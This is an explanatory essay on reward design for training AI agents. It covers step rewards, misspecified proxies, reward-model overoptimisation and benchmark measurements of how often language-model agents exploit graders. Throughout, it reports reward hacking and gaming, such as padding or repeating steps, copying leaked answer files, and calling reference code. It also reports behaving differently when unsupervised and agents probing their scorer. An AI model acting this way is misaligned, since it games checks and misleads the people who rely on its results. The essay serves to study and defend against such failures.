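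Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step reward encouraged good habits, such as looking at the footage, and that the agent later overdid them until it had no turns left. The way they compared scores may also have contributed, although they do not test this. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect new footage and earn +1, while the eighth writes its finished list of shots to a file, a routine operation that earns 0. The comparison gives the eighth attempt −2.5. After multiplying by λ, it gets about −1.2 and the other seven get about +0.2 each. Only a good outcome score could offset this large penalty for finishing the work.

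The judge penalised repetition only if the agent ran the same command with the same result on three turns in a row. An agent that looked at a slightly different part of the film each time would have avoided this penalty.

Even the fixed step reward helped on the longest task, sound and transitions, scoring 0.239 compared with 0.201 for the outcome reward alone. Good and bad turns were most mixed in this task, so the outcome reward was least able to separate them. The encouragement to keep working may also have done less harm here, because the task needs many turns anyway. The untrained agent took 87 turns on it, compared with 15 to 22 on the others.

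Fading the step reward out produced the best overall score, 0.447. The agent still looked at far more images than the one trained on outcomes alone, but its last 20 updates rewarded only the result, and it usually finished. Nearly all of the gain over the outcome reward came from the sound and transitions tasks. On the other three tasks, the two averages were 0.568 and 0.559, too close to show a difference.

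Zhao and colleagues did only one training run per method, so some of the differences could be due to chance, although a rise from 0.3% to 44.1% in unfinished runs is hard to explain by chance. They also chose when to fade the reward after seeing where the fixed reward went wrong. A designer with a new task would not know the right moment in advance.

They also tried giving feedback on every token, which was the most detailed feedback in the study and gave the worst results. The agent learned to imitate the word choices of a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When it was given a suggestion for each turn, the score was 0.044, and in a third of the runs the agent never looked at an image. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the agent had much less practice.

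### Repetition that passes for work

Step rewards can also encourage a model to keep repeating the same useful action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to compare two answers, write criticisms of them and choose the better one. An outcome reward is unusually weak for this task, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Even when existing judge models chose the better answer, their criticisms were often flawed, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a smaller specialised model. In mathematics, flawed reasoning rarely accompanied a correct answer, since a wrong method seldom leads to the right number.

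The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer. They first measured recall, the share of the reviewer's points that the model also made. The model learned to write many criticisms, because some were bound to match. If the reviewer made two points, a list of 20 criticisms that includes both has perfect recall, even if the other 18 are useless.

The researchers switched to the F1 score, which is high only if recall is high and most of the model's criticisms match as well. In longer training runs, the model then learned to repeat the same criticisms. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

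Repetition can inflate this measure. Suppose the reviewer made two points, and the model writes four criticisms, one of which matches a point of the reviewer's. Recall is 50%, the share of matching criticisms is 25%, and the F1 score is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching criticism nine more times, 10 of its 13 criticisms match, and the score rises to 0.61. The bonus required a score above 0.5, so repetition alone would earn it. The same arithmetic made twelve small steps look better than three. The researchers instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

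Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, anticipate a similar problem in software work. Their agent first writes a plan with several stages, each with conditions to meet. Programs check the conditions where possible, and a language model judges the rest. The researchers warn that if a condition requires repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result, an agent could satisfy it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. They designed against this possibility but do not report how often it happened.

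Their defence is to use programs that check for repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and other known tricks. These checks work only as long as the agent repeats itself in the expected way. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses that reached the right answer. They tried using a program that measures repetition to give such responses no reward, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program did not detect.

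### Step rewards hidden in an outcome reward

Separate step scores have all these problems, and they may not be necessary. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that the grouping method already contains step rewards when it uses only outcomes. Zhao and colleagues say the result holds under mild assumptions.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four begin with step A, and three of them succeed. The other four begin with step B, and only one succeeds. Half of all the attempts succeed, so the method gives each success a score of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts that begin with A average +0.5, and those that begin with B average −0.5. The method therefore encourages A and discourages B, as it would if a judge had scored the two steps by how often they lead to success. These scores come from the outcomes alone, so there is no judge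 whose mistakes the model could exploit.

This works best when several attempts share the same beginning. Once an attempt differs from all the others, its remaining steps share a single outcome score, and comparing it with the others gives no further information about which of those steps helped. Eight attempts at a short mathematics problem may share several steps, but eight runs of an editing agent are likely to diverge within a few turns and continue separately for dozens more. Over many updates, the algorithm can still learn which kinds of turn tend to appear in successful runs, but only slowly.

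The video-editing results are consistent with this explanation. The outcome reward did about as well as the fading step reward on the three shorter tasks and clearly worse on the longest one. The results do not confirm the explanation, because the tasks differ in what the agent has to do as well as in length.

### Comparing the remedies

Worst-step scoring is the most direct answer to padding, because extra steps can never raise the total. But one false alarm from the judge ruins a good solution's score. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another. A correct solution then has a 36% chance of passing every check if it is written in 20 steps, and an 86% chance if it is written in three. The model can therefore still gain by writing fewer and larger steps, or none, as it did when it learned to say "Thank you".

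If the designer fades out the step reward, its judge only has to be useful at the start of training, before the agent has learned the judge's weaknesses. The outcome reward then corrects habits that the agent has taken too far. This suits long tasks on which the agent needs early guidance. But if the agent still almost never succeeds when the step reward disappears, the outcome reward will give it little to learn from. The designer therefore has to watch the step scores and the outcomes separately. In the video-editing study, the point where step scores rose and outcomes fell was a clear sign that the step reward had lasted too long.

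An agent that can only be penalised can't collect reward by doing more of something. Wang and colleagues apply this rule to individual commands in *Lean4AgenticRL*, where a suspicious command loses reward and an ordinary one earns nothing extra. The penalty is severe even in a successful run, where a step normally receives between 0.5 and 1.5 but one with a suspicious command receives −1. An ordinary step in a failed run receives −0.8 if its stage met its conditions. However, an agent that does nothing also avoids every penalty, so penalties need to be combined with a reward for results.

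The same researchers cap the positive reward for completing a stage at half the size of the outcome reward. They apply it only when every attempt in a group fails or at least three-quarters succeed. Outcomes differ least in those groups, so the model learns the least from them. In the other groups, the algorithm uses the outcome alone. The trained models scored about 10 percentage points higher than the models they started from, on average over three benchmarks. That gain comes from the whole training method, so it does not show how much the limits contributed.

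A designer can also make the step reward depend on the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues gave their judge models the bonus for good criticisms only if they also chose the better answer, and a model that chose wrongly earned nothing. This prevents a model from earning reward from its steps alone, but when the model chooses correctly, the bonus still rewards anything that scores well on the similarity measure, including repetition.

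The stricter version rewards the result only if the judge also accepts the steps. Thinking without solving, an empty answer, and a failed solution split into many correct steps all earn nothing. A lucky guess with bad reasoning also earns nothing, which makes this rule attractive where correct answers are easy to guess. However, the reward is even rarer than an ordinary outcome reward. If the model reaches the right result in 10% of attempts and the judge passes 36% of correct solutions, only 3.6% of attempts earn anything. The judge's false alarms also encourage the model to use fewer steps, as they do under worst-step scoring. A model that never succeeds gets no help, although helping such a model is one of the main reasons to use step scores.

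Most of these remedies rely on some independent check of the result, though Rahman and colleagues came closest to doing without one. Their most successful judge wrote an assessment of every step, with explanations, and then an overall verdict. The reward was that verdict alone, subject to the rules about the form of the answer. The model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on true answers. With a judge that did not write explanations, the average was 44.1%.

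The model in training had 7 billion parameters, while the judge had 14 billion and had learned from the verdicts of a model with 32 billion, so the trained model's advantage may come partly from the knowledge of larger models. The researchers also tried a different rule for using step scores in the reward, which credits only the right steps in accepted solutions and penalizes only the wrong steps in rejected ones. With this rule, accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose from 41% to 44%. But without a penalty for extra steps, the model again learned to write longer and longer solutions. The judge found few errors in them, so the rule had almost nothing left to filter.

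## Testing the reward as the agent becomes more capable

Some of the failures described in earlier sections appeared only after the agent had improved. The mathematics model that ended up answering "Thank you" had trained well for more than 200 steps, and the video-editing agent's results began to worsen only after 30 updates. A designer who stopped testing before these failures appeared would have approved both rewards.

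Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every incomplete reward ranks some policies in the wrong order. A designer who checks the reward on paper finds only the errors in the cases they think to compare. The remaining errors do no harm until the agent is capable enough to find the bad policies that the reward favours, so a successful test with a weak agent is poor evidence that the reward will work for a strong one.

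### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with four simulators. The agents controlled cars on a road network, set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. For each task, the researchers defined a true reward but trained the agents on deliberately flawed proxies for it.

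| Fault in the proxy | Example from the traffic simulator | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity for the aim | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Measurement in too few places | Speed monitored only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, usually while the proxy reward rose. With the other four, the true reward did not fall. In Riverraid, for example, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points in the game, because they survived long enough to pass more checkpoints. Nine proxies are too few to show which kind of fault is the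 most dangerous.

Network size is only one form of capability. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more precisely, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. Longer training exposed a fault in one Riverraid proxy that tests with larger networks had missed. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, and as training went on, the true reward rose at first and then declined.

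### The car that stops merging

In the clearest failure, cars had to join a highway from an on-ramp. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down.

Suppose 20 cars each travel one kilometre. If they all merge and drive at 20 metres per second, the average journey takes 50 seconds. If one car waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other 19 might drive at 25 metres per second. The average speed rises to 23.75 metres per second, but the average journey now takes at least 68 seconds.

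In four of the five harmful cases, including this one, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. This is probably because training settles on the policy with the highest proxy return among those the agent can learn. An exploit has no effect on behaviour until the agent can carry it out, but then it needs only a slightly higher proxy return than the intended policy to replace it altogether. A plot of true reward against network size may therefore show no sign of the change beforehand, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch such failures.

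Checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually agree would not have reliably revealed the harm either. The researchers compared proxy and true returns over 30 episodes, once for an agent at the start of training and once for a trained agent. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where optimising the proxy did harm. Only the average-speed proxy on the merging road correlated negatively with the true return.

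Two of the five failures are debatable. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The researchers priced an emergency hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks reduced the health risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Many patients would still prefer that treatment. In the COVID task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward because that included the political damage from acting before the public could see a need. In both cases, the agent failed by a standard that the researchers chose and other people might reject, whereas almost anyone would call the car on the ramp a failure.

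### How far to optimise a reward model

A designer who uses a reward model also has to decide how long to train against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as this training continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.

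The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model's answers from where they started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

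best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both curves start at 0, rise to a peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n:

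| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |

Choosing from 24 million answers gives no better quality than choosing from six, although the proxy score is much higher. The best-of-n formula was fitted to data with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy models barely did better than chance.

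Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold reward on average. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold reward on average. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy consistently overrating answers that become common only after heavy optimisation.

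A result from Gao and colleagues seems to conflict with the traffic experiments, though it is weak evidence because it comes from only two model sizes. Their language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting policy. Perhaps both models could already write any answer that would fool the proxy, while the small traffic networks could not yet learn the behaviour of the large ones. That would fit Pan and colleagues' definition of an agent's power as the range of policies it can effectively search.

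The rise and fall in quality is better established than the formulas for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A designer therefore can't look up where quality will peak and has to measure it during training.

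### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) introduced the looser test for hackability, which compares an optimised policy with a reference policy, called the base policy. In this test, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the base policy is ordinary human driving, average speed correlates positively with the true reward, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. But people hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation contains almost no information about that behaviour.

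They prove a limit on how much can go wrong. If each gain over the base policy is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r.

Here χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state-action pair. Each pair has a ratio, the new policy's visit frequency divided by the base policy's, and χ² is the average of that ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

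Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If the policy spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's time, it visits each twice as often, so χ² = 1 and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If those situations make up only a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² = 4 and the lower bound falls to −0.25, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. χ² is very large for a car that parks on the ramp.

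The remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return during training. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the two policies' actions rather than the situations they end up in. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not in the insulin simulator, where an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each decision barely changes its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Relying on actions may be one reason why their results were mixed. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

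Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on tasks that included three of the same simulators, although they made health the true reward in the insulin task and included the cost of insulin in the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
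| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on visits (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic task it achieved only 11%. These figures use the best of several penalty weights, and a designer without the true reward could not have picked it that way. The theory suggests a weight, but the designer has to estimate r by measuring the true reward on some of the base policy's behaviour. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that is new, such as AlphaGo's move 37. It suits a designer who already has an acceptable policy and wants a better one of the same kind.

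### How often language-model agents exploit a flaw

Training can create a problem that was absent from the starting model. In another of the safety gridworlds that Çağatan and Zhao used, the agent is penalised for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but taking it unsupervised still lowers the hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, with no gap between the two. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although the researchers stopped that run before it had converged. The larger model was better at what the designer wanted, but its reward still overstated its performance by about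 15 points.

Other researchers measure how often finished models take an exploit when one is available. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave 12 models text games and a simulated file system. They planted exploits in the file system, such as a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, or the opponent's instructions, so that a program could detect when a model used one. On average, models used an exploit in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each run consisted of three games and counted if the model used an exploit in any of them. Opening the solution file counted as using an exploit, so the rate may include some runs in which the model was only exploring the file system.

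*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs or speeding up programs, without deliberately planting loopholes. The workspace left some of the grader's files within reach, as many public benchmarks do. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two commands, while doing the task as intended took about eight. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates do not describe the strongest agents of late 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by o3 in June 2025. Thaman considers this behaviour similar to what he saw in tasks that measured running time.

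*BAITBENCH* (2026), which gives agents machine-learning tasks with deliberate shortcuts, found a rate of 57.1% across seven agents. The three rates differ so much partly because the benchmarks vary in how easy exploits are to find and in what counts as an exploit. None of the rates measures how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to exploit the grader. An honest solution now took about 23 commands instead of 12, and every model exploited the grader more often:

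| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Roth and colleagues found the same for most models when they made Wordle and two other puzzles harder. A reward that passes its tests on easy tasks can therefore fail on hard ones, even if the agent does not change.

The type of training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were built from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The comparison is suggestive, but their later training differed in other ways too. Small differences between low rates deserve little weight. Each category has ten tasks of six steps, so a single exploit should give a rate of 1.7%, yet Thaman reports 0.4% for V3 in one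 category.

Removing opportunities for reward hacking worked better than telling agents not to do it. When Roth and colleagues forbade hacking, the rate fell but not to zero. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts about valid methods lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grader and checked intermediate steps, exploits fell from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed. Protecting the grader may get harder as agents improve. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR reported in August 2026 that their main aim seemed to be to learn how their scorer worked.

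### Exploits during training

An exploit does more damage during training, because the algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat it. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to add features to existing software. Some agents found copies of the correct code in leftover build folders, installation packages and caches. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers then removed the copies and protected the test files.

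*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often just called the reference program it was supposed to replace. It rarely wrote a correct program of its own, so almost all the attempts that earned a reward were probably ones that called the reference. The grouping method then favours these attempts heavily, as it favoured the agents that drowned early over those that wandered.

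The researchers switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which could solve more of the tasks without exploiting the reward. It found a less obvious exploit, which was to rewrite the simple operations and leave the computationally intensive one, the only one worth speeding up, to the existing software library. The researchers then gave no reward to any program that used the library's operations. They also tried a progress reward for programs that compiled or ran, and the model learned to write programs that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

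A more capable agent succeeds honestly more often, which leaves it less reason to cheat, but it can also use more complicated exploits. Which effect is stronger depends on the task, so a designer can't assume that a more capable agent will be either safer or more dangerous than the last one.

### Four checks

Before training starts, the designer should choose a measure of the outcome and keep it out of the reward. For the traffic agent, this could be journey time. For a coding agent, it could be a set of tests that the agent never sees. The measure can be slow or expensive, because the designer needs it only occasionally. It won't cover everything that matters, and it becomes less reliable with use. A designer who trains 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best outcome is doing best-of-n on the outcome measure. Choosing among 20 versions is unlikely to make the measure much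 less reliable, but after hundreds of revisions the designer needs a new one.

During training, the designer should plot this measure against the proxy reward, much as Knox suggests plotting the task return against the return with hints. If the two diverge, the designer can go back to the version of the agent with the best outcome. This check can miss a small decline, because with 100 test episodes and a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points. It would also have missed the agents that copied the correct code, because a copy of a correct program passes hidden tests too.

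For that reason, somebody should also read the episodes with the highest proxy reward. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a random sample of ten attempts would have had a 27% chance of containing no copied code, compared with about 0.4% for a random sample of ten rewarded attempts. The reader can still overlook an exploit that looks like good work. The model's written reasoning helps, but Thaman found an explicit justification in only 72% of the exploits where reasoning was visible. High-scoring episodes may not reveal harm that earns no extra reward, such as the robot's entry into the lava, so the designer should also read some ordinary and low-scoring ones.

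Finally, the designer should repeat all of this whenever the agent gets stronger, whether through a larger network, longer training, finer control or better sensors, and should add harder tasks to the tests each time. Nobody can test an agent stronger than the strongest one they have, and results from current agents may not predict how a stronger one will behave, since the traffic agents changed their behaviour abruptly. If the next agent has to go into use before anyone can test it thoroughly, a penalty for departing from the last approved policy can limit how much its behaviour changes, though it also prevents some improvements.
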